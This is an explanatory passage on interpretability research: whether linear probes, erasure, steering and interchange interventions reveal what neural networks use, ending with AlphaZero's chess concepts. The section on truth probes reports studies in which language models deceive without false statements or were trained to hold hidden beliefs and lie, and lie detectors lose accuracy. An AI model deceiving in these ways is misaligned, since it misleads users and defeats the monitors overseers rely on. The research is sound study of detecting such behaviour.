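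The network was the same in both cases, so the differences came from the pictures. For instance, dogs appear in 12 percent of the Pascal photographs and 0.5 percent of the ADE20k photographs. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using pictures that resemble the network's training data. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is testable only if it specifies the model, the layer, the concept and the data. One well-known set of word vectors solved 75 percent of the analogies in one test and less than 30 percent in a larger one.

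Another reason to doubt these explanations is that the concepts can be harder to detect than the classes they are meant to explain. If a network recognizes a bathroom by first recognizing a toilet and a shower, these objects should be easier to detect than the bathroom. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with linear classifiers on the features of a standard image network, and scored them by average precision, adjusted for how common each concept or class is. The median score was 7.6 percent for concepts and 37.5 percent for scenes. Bathrooms scored 43 percent, while the five concepts that best explained them ranged from 40 percent for toilets to 10 percent for screen doors. For bird photographs, the medians were 2.3 percent for the birds' features and 66 percent for their species.

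A concept that is hard to learn may still have some influence, since a network could use faint evidence for a toilet. But the probe for such a concept probably gets much of its accuracy from the rest of the bathroom. An explanation that uses the toilet to account for the scene would then be backward, because the probe would be using the scene to predict the toilet.

### Is a readable concept a main axis of the representation?

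A probe can be free of confounds and still give a false picture of how a network organizes its information. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that a good linear fit isn't enough to conclude that the network arranges its inputs along the concept, though researchers often make this inference. If a layer computes enough varied functions of its input, some weighted sum of them will approximate almost any smooth property, even when the network's weights are random. In the paper's simulation, a linear probe recovered two hidden quantities almost perfectly from a random network with only about 100 activations.

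To distinguish the cases, they reverse the regression and predict the activations from the concepts:

R²_rev = (variance in the activations that the concepts linearly explain) / (total variance in the activations)

If a layer has 100 independent activations of equal variance and one of them is exactly the concept, the probe has an R² of 1, but the concept explains only 1 percent of the layer's variance. No single direction in this layer could explain more, so Kutluozen and colleagues also divide R²_rev by the highest value that any set of the same number of directions could reach.

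In the simulation with 1,024 activations, R²_rev was about 0.2 for the random network and 0.99 for a network trained to report the two quantities with a penalty on large weights. For a network trained without the penalty, it was 0.78, although the probe was equally accurate. The training method can therefore change how prominent a concept is without changing how accurately a probe can predict it.

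They then tested DINOv3, an image network trained without labels, on drawn scenes with people and animals in known positions. Linear probes explained 88 percent of the variance in the positions, but the positions explained only 18 percent of the variance in the activations. With random weights, the positions explained 2 percent of the variance in the same network's activations. In one of the two drawing styles, the trained network reached 35 percent of the possible maximum and the random one 5 percent. Probes fitted on one style partly worked on the other. With another summary of the picture, the average correlation with the true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65. Training had clearly added structure related to position, but position did not dominate the representation. Among three sizes of DINOv3, the largest had the most accurate probes and the smallest share of activation variance explained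 by position.

A probe with a low R²_rev can still measure the concept it is named after, even if its direction has little variance. A network that serves many purposes can be expected to represent much besides the positions of people. R²_rev also underrates concepts that a network stores along a curve or in activations that are rarely large. But given this result, we can't conclude that a concept reflects how the network organizes what it computes just because a linear probe can read it. Kutluozen and colleagues expect this difference to matter for data unlike the probe's training data, where the structure that the probe ignores may determine what the network does.

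### "Truth" probes in language models

Whether a probe measures the concept it is named after matters in practice for probes meant to detect true statements, because people hope to use them as lie detectors. To build one, a researcher runs true and false statements through a language model and fits a probe to the activations near the end of each statement. Truth correlates with other properties in such a collection, so the probe could measure truth or one of those properties. For example, "Tripoli is a city in Libya" is true, but it is also something that people often write, and it joins two names that belong together.

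Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, used negated statements to test whether probes detect truth or something that merely correlates with it. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's method, which uses a small neural network as the probe, and applied it to Meta's LLaMA 30B. Probes trained on statements about animals, cities, companies and other subjects were 81 to 83 percent accurate on scientific facts, a subject absent from their training data. On negated scientific facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy was 37 to 41 percent, worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific facts and 550 labeled negations about companies to the training data raised it only to between 53 and 60 percent. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not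 in slightly different ones.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), they call it a live hypothesis that language models represent truth, since keeping track of truth would help a model predict many kinds of text. Other researchers soon reported better results. Marks and Tegmark found linear directions that separated true from false statements across topics and sentence structures. Bürger and colleagues traced the trouble with negation to a second direction, which separates true from false in opposite ways for affirmative and negated sentences.

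*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the results of Marks and Tegmark with those of a classifier given only the words and short phrases in a statement. On most of their datasets, this classifier's accuracy was close to chance. In the strongest case, probes fitted to comparisons of numbers were 97 percent accurate on statements about Spanish translations, in both a 13-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model, while the wording classifier was 49 percent accurate. Statements about numbers and statements about translations have little in common except that they can be true or false, so this is good evidence that the probes measured something more general than wording.

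But the training data for those probes included both "larger than" and "smaller than". Probes trained only on "larger than" were 7 percent accurate on "smaller than" in the 13-billion-parameter model and 55 percent accurate in the larger model. The wording classifier scored zero. This is probably because a probe that has learned which number should come first in a "larger than" statement will be wrong every time on "smaller than". If "fifty is larger than thirty" is true, "fifty is smaller than thirty" is false. When a probe is trained on both kinds of comparison, the order of the numbers alone no longer predicts whether a statement is true. The choice of training statements can determine whether a probe learns a confound or something closer to truth.

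The choice of layer can also change what a probe measures, even when accuracy on the kind of statements it was fitted to barely changes. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted linear probes at every layer of four models. In the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B, probes fitted to statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward. Between layers 4 and 10, however, they ranked negated statements almost exactly backward, with an AUROC near 0. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negation well. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation explained about 38 percent of the variance related to truth, and the direction that doesn't reverse explained about 10 percent. The two were equal at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, and after that the direction that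 doesn't reverse explained more.

This can't fully explain the failures that Levinstein and Herrmann found, because they probed the last layers of their model, where negation should have caused little trouble. They used an older model, a different kind of probe and more varied statements, and nobody has shown which of these explains the different results.

Poulis and colleagues found truth directions that, even in the best layers, were reliable mainly for facts a model can recall. A truth direction appeared only in later layers for arithmetic and for statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. Probes transferred much less well as statements took more steps to check. Asking the model to judge whether the statement was correct also changed the direction. The idea that a model has a single "truth direction" is therefore too simple, although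 some probes measure factual correctness well within limits.

A probe that separates true statements from false ones may still fail to detect lies, because lying means asserting what one believes to be false, and a model's beliefs may differ from the facts researchers used as labels. Deception also includes misleading with true statements. Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some open-source models can reliably deceive without saying anything false. Even a probe that correctly marked every false statement would miss this kind of deception.

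*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on models that appeared to believe the opposite of what they said. Cooney trained 13 reasoning models to hold hidden beliefs, verified the beliefs in the models' written reasoning, and showed that they carried over to new tasks. The study compared two activation probes, a classifier based on the model's output probabilities, and a judge that reads the written reasoning. Among 31 open-weight models that lied because a prompt gave them a motive, all four detectors worked better on the more capable ones. On the 13 trained models, both probes and the output classifier became much less accurate. The judge's accuracy remained at 82 percent, averaged over lies and honest answers, but it had an advantage because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible in the reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims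 about what a model believes.

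## Does the model use the information a probe finds?

A network's answer may not depend on a concept, even if a probe measures that concept correctly. Suppose a layer has two activations, and the rest of the network outputs three times the first activation. If the second activation records whether the queen can be captured, a probe can read the concept perfectly, but changing that activation can't change the answer. The second activation's direction lies in the null space of the later weights, the set of directions that those weights map to zero.

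Real networks can contain information they don't use, because training changes the weights only to improve the answers, and information that doesn't make the answers worse can remain. It may be left over from the input, like the verb tense that Ravichander and colleagues recovered from networks that didn't need it. It may also be information that an earlier layer has already used.

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) split the computation of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, into many sparse features and traced which ones raised a toxicity probe's score and which ones raised the score of the next word. Removing features that mattered only to the probe cut the average toxicity score from 103 to 41 and never changed the next word. Removing features that mattered only to the next word changed it every time and left the toxicity score almost the same. Removing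 features that contributed to both lowered the toxicity score by 66 and changed the next word in 38 percent of cases. Some separation between the first two groups was to be expected, since the researchers had picked those features because they contributed to one outcome and not the other. The next word is also a narrow measure of what a model does with a concept.

### Erasing a direction

The most direct test is to remove the concept and see whether the network gets worse at its task. If v is a probe's direction, scaled to length one, the simplest erasure subtracts the part of the activations that lies along it:

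z′ = z − (v·z)v

The rest of the network then runs on z′. One subtraction is rarely enough to remove the concept, because a new probe can often find it along another direction. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) therefore used iterative nullspace projection (INLP). This method fits a linear classifier, removes its directions, fits another to what is left, and continues until the classifiers do no better than guessing the most common label.

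"Amnesic Probing" removed six grammatical and semantic properties, one at a time, from the last layer of BERT and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. With the word visible in the input, BERT was right 94 percent of the time before any removal. Removing information about detailed parts of speech cut this to 12 percent. Removing information about where phrases begin left it at 94 percent, although a probe could detect these boundaries with 85 percent accuracy. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the drop in BERT's accuracy, though six properties are too few to rule out a relationship.

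Phrase boundaries may still matter elsewhere in BERT, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers process them. When the researchers hid the word from BERT, as happens during its training, removing information about phrase endings lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 percent, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3 percent. A negative result therefore applies only to the layer and kind of input tested.

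Erasure can also damage a network just by removing too much. To remove grammatical relations between words, INLP took out 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. When Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions as a control, that alone cut accuracy to 12 percent. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of the experiment with two gentler methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between the average activation of that class and the average of the others. LEACE makes the smallest change that prevents any linear classifier from detecting the concept. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent after each removal, with the matching random control in brackets.

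| Property removed | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With INLP, random removal lowered performance more than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so we can't attribute the drop to grammar. With the gentler methods, random removal lowered performance by less than half a point, while removing detailed parts of speech lowered it by 23 to 29 points. BERT seems to use parts of speech to predict words, but much less than the original figures suggested.

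Erasure can also remove too little. LEACE guarantees only that linear classifiers can't detect the concept, so later nonlinear layers may still recover it. The network may also hold a second copy of the information at another word's position. If erasing a concept doesn't change the model's behavior, the model may not use the concept, or the erasure may be incomplete.

### Adding a direction

Steering pushes the activations toward a concept:

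z′ = z + αv

The researcher chooses the direction v and the step size α and measures how the output changes. The derivative in TCAV describes the same change for a very small α. Lee and colleagues list many examples in language models, including vectors that make text more positive or less toxic. In one example, Templeton and colleagues increased the activation of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began to write about the bridge. Researchers have run similar interventions on networks that play Othello, chess and Sokoban.

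Successful steering proves that a direction can influence the output, but not that activations on ordinary inputs vary along that direction in a way that explains the network's answers. Steering may also change the activations far more than any natural difference would. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that some experiments multiply a feature's value by up to 15. Such activations did not occur in training, so the later layers' response to them may reveal little about how the network normally works.

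### Swapping a value between two inputs

An interchange avoids arbitrary step sizes by taking the concept's value from a real input. The researcher runs a base input and a source input that differ in the concept, and replaces the base's value along v with the source's value:

z′ = z_base + (v·z_source − v·z_base)v

Interchange tests whether the output changes to what it should be if the base input had the source input's concept value. *Understanding AI from the Inside* distinguishes this test, which shows whether the information is enough to produce the model's behavior, from erasure, which shows whether the information matters to that behavior.

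Even if both values occur naturally, their combination may not. Suppose a network's activations always lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the center and outside the circle. Grant and colleagues found that three common intervention methods produced activations outside the natural distribution. Some of these shifts are harmless, for instance if they lie in the null space of the layers that follow. Others can activate pathways that the network doesn't normally use, and the output may then seem to confirm the researcher's hypothesis. As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues added a training penalty that keeps the altered activations close to natural ones. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, this reduced the shift without making the interventions less accurate.

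Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described a case in which an interchange succeeds through the wrong pathway. Their example is a tiny network that copies its input x. Its three hidden activations are (x, 0, x), and its output is

output = 0×h₁ + 2×h₂ + 1×h₃

On every input, the answer comes entirely from h₃. The output does not depend on h₁, and h₂ is always zero. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, swapping the value along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ changes the hidden activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2×2 + 1 = 5, which is the source's answer, although h₃ has not changed. The direction varies with the input because of h₁ and affects the output because of h₂, but the network uses neither to compute its answer.

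Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2, in a layer that earlier work had judged nearly irrelevant to the task. They tested for it by removing the part of a direction that later weights ignore and checking whether most of the effect disappeared.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) showed that this check can reject a correct direction. In the tiny network, h₃ is clearly the correct direction. But part of it lies in the null space of the output weights, because raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Removing that part eliminates 80 percent of the effect, so the check marks h₃ as an illusion. Wu and colleagues also point out that the swaps in GPT-2 produced the intended answer at most 4.2 percent of the time. They see such cases as a result of how networks spread information across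 activations, not as illusions.

The reply weakens the check and the GPT-2 evidence, but the example still shows a limit of interchanges. An interchange along the wrong direction produced a perfect result, so success alone can't identify the pathway a network ordinarily uses to reach its answers. Makelov and colleagues also report a direction in GPT-2 that they confirmed with separate experiments on the components that write and read it. They think the problem is less likely when the interchange is made in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output.

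### Learning a direction from its effects

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which searches for the direction that works best in interchanges, instead of fitting a probe and testing it afterward. The researcher first writes a simple causal model of the task, such as "compare the two objects, then answer". This model specifies the correct output for each swap. DAS then adjusts the direction, or a set of directions, to make that output as probable as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new swaps that produce the specified output.

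In the original experiments, DAS found perfect matches for two concepts: whether two things are equal and whether one word's meaning entails another's. But the researchers could break the entailment representation down into information about which words were present. A perfect match therefore doesn't show that the named concept is the most basic thing a set of directions represents.

DAS can also exaggerate the effect because it trains on the outcome. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) noticed that swapping along a learned direction often changes the output more than copying the complete state at the same place. They explain how this can happen. Suppose the source differs from the base by (1, 0), and the output is the sum of the two activations. Copying the whole difference raises the output by 1. Swapping only along the direction (0.92, 0.38), which lies between the actual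 difference and the direction of steepest increase in the output, raises it by 0.92 × 1.31 = 1.21. The increase is larger because the swap also raises the second activation by 0.35, even though the two inputs don't differ there.

DAS usually minimizes cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the specified answer becomes more probable, so it tends to find such in-between directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in 14 language models at the last state before the output, where copying the whole state reproduces the source's answer exactly. DAS had a larger effect than copying the whole state in 1,103 of 1,168 cases. Across models, the median effect ranged from 1.6 to 3 times the whole-state effect. When they trained DAS to match the whole-state effect instead, the typical difference was 3 percent.

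At 16,489 of 18,221 places deeper inside six small models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output even though copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, but most of these changes were small. A large DAS effect is therefore not strong evidence by itself, and researchers should also report the effect of copying the whole state.

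### Why an accurate probe can have no effect

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) used interchange and steering to test how the way a probe is fitted affects its direction. They call a probe intervention-faithful if changing the activations along its direction changes the output as a real change in the concept should. They measure this with the intervention loss, the average squared difference between the output after the intervention and the correct output for the new concept value.

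Their explanation starts with the principal directions of the activations. These are at right angles to one another, and the activations' values along them are uncorrelated across the dataset. A linear regression can therefore choose its weight for each direction separately. Write z_j for example j's value along one principal direction and f_j for its concept value, both with their averages subtracted. The weight w minimizes

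L(w) = Σ (w·z_j − f_j)² + λw²

Ordinary least squares sets λ to zero. Ridge regression uses a positive λ, which penalizes large weights and is a form of regularization. Setting the derivative to zero gives w(Σz_j² + λ) = Σz_j·f_j. Dividing both sides by n, the number of examples, gives

w = covariance / (variance + λ/n)

Here the covariance is between the concept and the activations along the direction, and the variance is of those same activations. Without regularization, a direction with tiny variance can get a huge weight even if its covariance with the concept is also tiny.

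| Direction | Covariance | Variance | Weight if λ = 0 | Weight if λ/n = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 10 | 0.01 |
| Loud | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The quiet direction may be unrelated to the concept. Even then, chance alone typically produces a sample covariance of about the product of their standard deviations divided by √n, where n is the number of examples. With standard deviations of 0.01 for the quiet direction and 1 for the concept, 100 examples would typically give a covariance of about 0.01 × 1/√100 = 0.001.

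The probe can still predict well because the activations vary little along the quiet direction. That direction typically contributes 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 to the prediction, compared with 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 for the loud one. But the probe's direction depends only on the weights, so it points almost entirely along the quiet direction. Suppose two inputs differ by 2 along the loud direction and are identical along the quiet one. An interchange along the unregularized probe changes the loud value by about 0.001, while an interchange along the ridge probe changes it by almost the full 2.

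As λ grows very large, the ridge regression weights become proportional to the covariances between the activations and the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, this is the direction of the pattern-based CAV that Pahde and colleagues proposed, so ridge regression lies between that method and ordinary least squares. A high-variance direction that has no covariance with the concept gets no weight, so ridge regression doesn't simply favor high-variance directions.

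Emneby and colleagues tested the theory on Llama-2-7B with 8,000 prompts about people born between 1900 and 1999. They fitted probes for birth year to the 4,096 activations at the end of each name in layer 8. Then they swapped two people's values along a probe's direction and had the model complete "was born in 19". They computed the expected decade from the probabilities of the ten possible next digits and compared it with the decade of the person whose value was swapped in. As a reference, they trained a DAS direction to make this difference small.

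| Direction | Error in reading birth year | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 85° |
| Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26° |
| DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

The unregularized probe predicted birth years best, but its intervention loss was the same as with no intervention. Ridge and DAS roughly halved the loss. The ridge probe's direction was also close to the DAS direction, although its weights were fitted only to predict birth years. The ridge probe put little weight on the direction with the most variance, which varied about 6,700 times as much as the ridge probe's own direction. To check whether the unregularized probe's directions might work in combination, the researchers used DAS to search among the 100 directions with the largest weights, and found nothing that changed the output.

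Emneby and colleagues repeated the comparison on a small transformer trained to predict symbols from a process with three hidden states. An ideal predictor tracks the probability of each state, so the correct output after any change in these probabilities is known exactly. When they steered the activations toward new state probabilities, the intervention loss was 0.214 for the unregularized probe, 0.0020 for ridge and 0.0019 for DAS. Yet the unregularized probe's error in reading the probabilities was about one-fortieth of the ridge probe's. One direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 92 percent of the unregularized probe's squared weight. The data contained every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so sampling noise can't explain the covariance, and they do not identify its source.

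In the main experiments, the researchers fitted and scored the probes on the same data. They also ran one check on each network with part of the data held out. For birth years, the unregularized probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge probe's barely changed (0.27 to 0.28), so an ordinary held-out test would have exposed the problem. Such a test would have missed it in the small transformer, where the unregularized probe still read the beliefs about ten times as well as the ridge probe on held-out sequences and still had no effect on the output.

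The ridge results need caution too. Emneby and colleagues chose λ by comparing intervention losses, so the reported loss is the best of about a dozen. A loss of 7.1 corresponds to a typical error of 2.7 decades, compared with 3.7 without intervention. Some of that error may be because Llama doesn't know everyone's birth year. The study covers only one full-sized language model and only continuous concepts, while most probes are yes-or-no classifiers. The derivation explains why an unregularized probe can fail, but it doesn't guarantee that a regularized one will find a direction the network uses. The practical advice is to choose the amount of regularization by testing interventions, not by maximizing accuracy.

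### Testing complete explanations

Many explanation methods give a set of concepts with an importance score for each. If the explanation is faithful, the concepts and their scores should be enough to work out the model's answer. In their CVPR 2026 benchmark, *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja test this with a measure called Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF). For each class, they multiply the strength of every concept in a picture by its importance and add up the results. They then compare these class scores with the model's own. One of their error measures is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities. It is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

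Before applying the measure, Kumar and Ahuja checked it on explanations of known quality. They started with a perfect explanation, which uses the final layer's own weights as concepts and importances. They then randomized the importances, and then the concepts as well. A sensible measure should give the perfect explanation a perfect score and give worse scores after each step. SURF's probability error rose from 0 to 0.862 and then to 0.883.

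Two earlier measures failed the check. The measure published with ICE rebuilds the layer's activations from the concepts and feeds them back into the model. It never uses the importances, so it still gave perfect scores when they were random. The measure published with ConceptSHAP trains an extra network with a million weights to rebuild the activations. In one version, the result matched the model's top class for 9 percent of pictures with the perfect explanation and 98 percent with random concepts. The extra network had learned the task itself, much as an overly powerful probe can.

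Other studies delete the supposedly important concepts and measure how much the model's performance drops. Kumar and Ahuja reject these tests without running them through the check. Setting a concept to zero may not remove it cleanly and can create unnatural activations, the same problems that affect erasure.

They scored seven methods that discover concepts automatically, with five concepts per class, on an image classifier for everyday objects.

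| Method | Probability error | Same top class as the model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2 |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7 |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4 |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9 |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3 |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2 |

Three methods did about as badly as random concepts or worse. ICE and CRAFT usually identified the model's top class but got the rest of the probabilities badly wrong. The sparse autoencoder, which describes each activation vector with a few active features, did best. SURF works only at the final layer, where each class score is a weighted sum of activations. It also requires that a simple weighted sum of concepts reproduce the output, so it penalizes methods designed to rebuild activations in a more complicated way. Reproducing the outputs also isn't a causal test, because it doesn't involve changing a concept inside the model.

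In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) explain a model's answer by testing which concepts it causally depends on. They search for the smallest sets of concepts that preserve the answer when all others in a fixed vocabulary are erased, and for the smallest sets whose erasure changes it. For some pictures that a model correctly labeled "ship", keeping only "harbor" was enough to preserve the answer. This method can find concepts that matter only in combination, which testing them one at a time would miss.

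Weaknesses in the erasure method affect the results. Canizales and colleagues compared three erasure methods on photographs of cars that the classifier ResNet18 had labeled correctly. Within its limits, the same search found an average of 1,602 answer-changing sets per picture with one method, 167 with LEACE and 56 with the third. In VGG19, another network, the third method often changed the answer before it had erased anything, so they had to leave it out.

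## Which human chess concepts can be read from AlphaZero?

While probes for photographs depend on people to decide which pictures show a concept, a program can label millions of chess positions exactly. McGrath and colleagues used such labels to search AlphaZero for the concepts that chess players use, though exact labels don't remove confounds.

### A network that learned without human games

Finding human concepts in a network is less surprising if its training data already reflects them. An image classifier trains on categories that people chose, and a language model trains on text that people wrote. AlphaZero learned chess from only the rules and games against itself.

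AlphaZero's network takes a position and the positions leading up to it, and produces two outputs. The policy output gives a probability for each possible next move. The value output predicts the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. During play, a search procedure tries sequences of moves and uses the network to judge the positions it reaches. The search usually finds better moves than the network would alone, so training adjusts the network to predict the search's move probabilities and the final result. The improved network then guides the search in the next games. McGrath and colleagues ran this cycle for a million training steps of 4,096 positions each. They studied the network without the search.

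AlphaZero was trained without human games, so it can't have picked up its concepts by copying people. But some concepts follow almost directly from the rules. A side that loses its queen for nothing usually loses the game, so any strong player needs something like the concept of material, the total value of a side's pieces. The input also marks the location of each type of piece separately, so AlphaZero didn't have to learn to tell a bishop from other pieces.

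### How the study fitted and checked its probes

The 16,384 activations in each of the network's 20 blocks consist of 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares. A block adds its own result to the activations it receives:

z_(d+1) = z_d + f_d(z_d)

Information from an early block therefore stays in the sum unless a later block cancels or obscures it.

McGrath and colleagues tested 209 concepts. They took 93 from Stockfish 8, a chess engine whose hand-written evaluation is a sum of named parts, such as material, mobility, king safety and threats. They coded the other 116 themselves. Many of these are simple facts about the board, such as whether the side to move is in check or has a pawn pinned to its king.

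The positions came from 100,000 human games in the ChessBase archive. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers used equal numbers of positions with and without the concept. This left fewer positions for rare concepts, but every probe had at least 50,363 to learn from, and most had close to 100,000. They fitted a separate probe for every concept at every block, which makes 4,180 probes for each saved version of the network. Each probe's weights minimize

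squared error + λ × (sum of the absolute weights)

The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, so the probe uses only some of the activations. The researchers chose λ by testing the probe's accuracy on positions not used to train it. Emneby and colleagues later found that a probe chosen this way may point in a direction that has no effect on the output.

For continuous concepts, the score is r². For yes-or-no concepts, it is accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1, which turns 90 percent accuracy into 0.8.

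The researchers compared these scores with three baselines, including probes on the raw input and probes on the untrained network. These two scored low for most concepts, so the later gains must come from what the network learned.

The third baseline, a probe fitted to random labels, scored zero at every block and training step. This is a weaker check than Hewitt and Liang's control task, where each word keeps the same random tag wherever it appears, so a powerful probe can memorize it. The researchers had removed duplicate positions, so even a powerful probe couldn't use the random label of one position to predict that of another. A score of zero therefore mainly rules out mistakes such as test answers leaking into the training data.

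None of the baselines tests concept alignment, because training may have made a confound easier to read too.

### When and where concepts became readable

For many concepts, probe scores stayed low until about 32,000 training steps and then rose quickly. In the trained network, scores typically increased over the first ten blocks and then leveled off. For example, from 64,000 steps onward, probes on the activations after ten blocks explained more than 75 percent of the variance in Stockfish's total score, which combines all the parts of its evaluation.

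| Concept | How readable it was |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's total score | Rose over the first ten blocks, then stayed level |
| Opponent threatens checkmate in one move | Kept rising through the network |
| Stockfish's threats score | Peaked in earlier blocks, then fell |
| Stockfish's imbalance score | Readable in early blocks but not in the last |
| Stockfish's material score | Became less readable in later blocks after 100,000 steps |
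| Some pawn concepts | Stayed low throughout |

The imbalance score adjusts the value of a player's pieces based on their combination, for example with a bonus for the bishop pair. The imbalance and threats scores both became harder to read in the activations of later blocks. The threats score also became harder to read late in training, when AlphaZero was at its strongest, so a stronger network doesn't always resemble Stockfish more closely. AlphaZero may have developed its own way of judging threats, or it may have combined threats with other considerations so that a linear probe could no longer separate them.

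The low scores for some pawn concepts are equally hard to interpret, since a more powerful probe might recover them.

McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later blocks either choose moves or compute features missing from their list of concepts. They also broke the activations into recurring patterns without using labels, and most of the patterns from later layers remain unexplained. The list therefore describes the first half of the network better than the second. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found that the late layers of another self-taught chess network increasingly favor safe play over aggression, which fits the idea that later layers help choose moves.

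### Twelve positions with a queen to capture

The total-score probe's largest errors suggest one way AlphaZero's judgment differs from Stockfish's. McGrath and colleagues examined the worst 0.05 percent of the probe's errors at block 10 of the fully trained network, about 15 of the 30,000 test positions. In 12 of them, the probe's estimate was more favorable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen.

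Suppose Black's queen has just taken White's queen, and White can recapture. White is a queen behind, but the next move will make the sides equal again. Stockfish's evaluation function doesn't have to account for the recapture, because Stockfish's search plays out such exchanges before using the score. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the recapture. A probe that reads AlphaZero's activations would then score White's position higher than Stockfish's function does.

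McGrath and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis. The mate-threat concept supports it, since that concept also requires looking one move ahead and became more readable deeper in the network. But a simple signal that White can take the queen could produce the same errors, without anything like a simulated recapture in the activations. The analysis also covers only a dozen positions, which the researchers explained after seeing them. The example still shows why a probe's errors deserve attention, because in these positions the probe's estimate was probably closer to the true state of the game than the Stockfish score it was trained to predict.

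### How the concepts relate to AlphaZero's evaluation

McGrath and colleagues also tested whether human concepts could predict the network's value output. They computed the concepts from the board, put them in a list c, and fitted

predicted value = tanh(w·c + b)

The function tanh keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. In the simplest version, c contains only the differences between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. If the fitted weight were 0.1 for a pawn and 0.5 for a rook, a side one pawn ahead would get a value of tanh(0.1) ≈ 0.10, and a side one rook ahead would get tanh(0.5) ≈ 0.46. Dividing the rook's weight by the pawn's gives the rook's worth in pawns, here 5.

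By 128,000 training steps, these ratios had come close to the values beginners learn, although nobody had given AlphaZero those values. Beginners learn that a knight or bishop is worth about 3 pawns, a rook about 5 and a queen about 9.

A second version used six broader Stockfish concepts. The weights for material and space were clearly different from zero after only 2,000 training steps. The weights for king safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps and became substantial from about 32,000, when many concepts also became readable inside the network. The weight for imbalance stayed near zero.

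The value output depends only on the last block. The probes could not read imbalance there, which is consistent with imbalance hardly helping to predict the value. But a concept that becomes harder to read in the later blocks may still matter. Stockfish's material score also became harder to read in those blocks, yet material remained a strong predictor of AlphaZero's evaluation. The network may have merged it into an overall judgment of the position.

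This analysis relates facts about the board to AlphaZero's final evaluation without using the activations, so it can't show that AlphaZero computes that evaluation from the internal signals the probes found. The analysis would give similar weights to a network that relied on other features if those features usually accompanied material. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that concept methods of this kind show "correlation and not causation," and that accurate probes don't show how concepts relate to the outputs.

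They also compared the timing with how AlphaZero played. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the study's authors, reviewed games between versions of the network before he saw the other results. The version at 32,000 training steps won all 100 of its games against the version at 16,000, which he attributed mainly to a better understanding of material. He thought the main advance by 64,000 steps was in king safety. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, the network also settled on standard opening moves. After White's most common first move, pawn to e4, the total probability it gave to four popular replies rose from 20 to 80 percent.

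The order in which Kramnik saw these skills appear matches the value analysis, where material came first and king safety later. His assessment is valuable because he based it only on the games, although it is one expert's view. The match in timing does not show whether the concepts caused the better play, since much else in the network changed over the same period.

### Do other training runs and networks agree?

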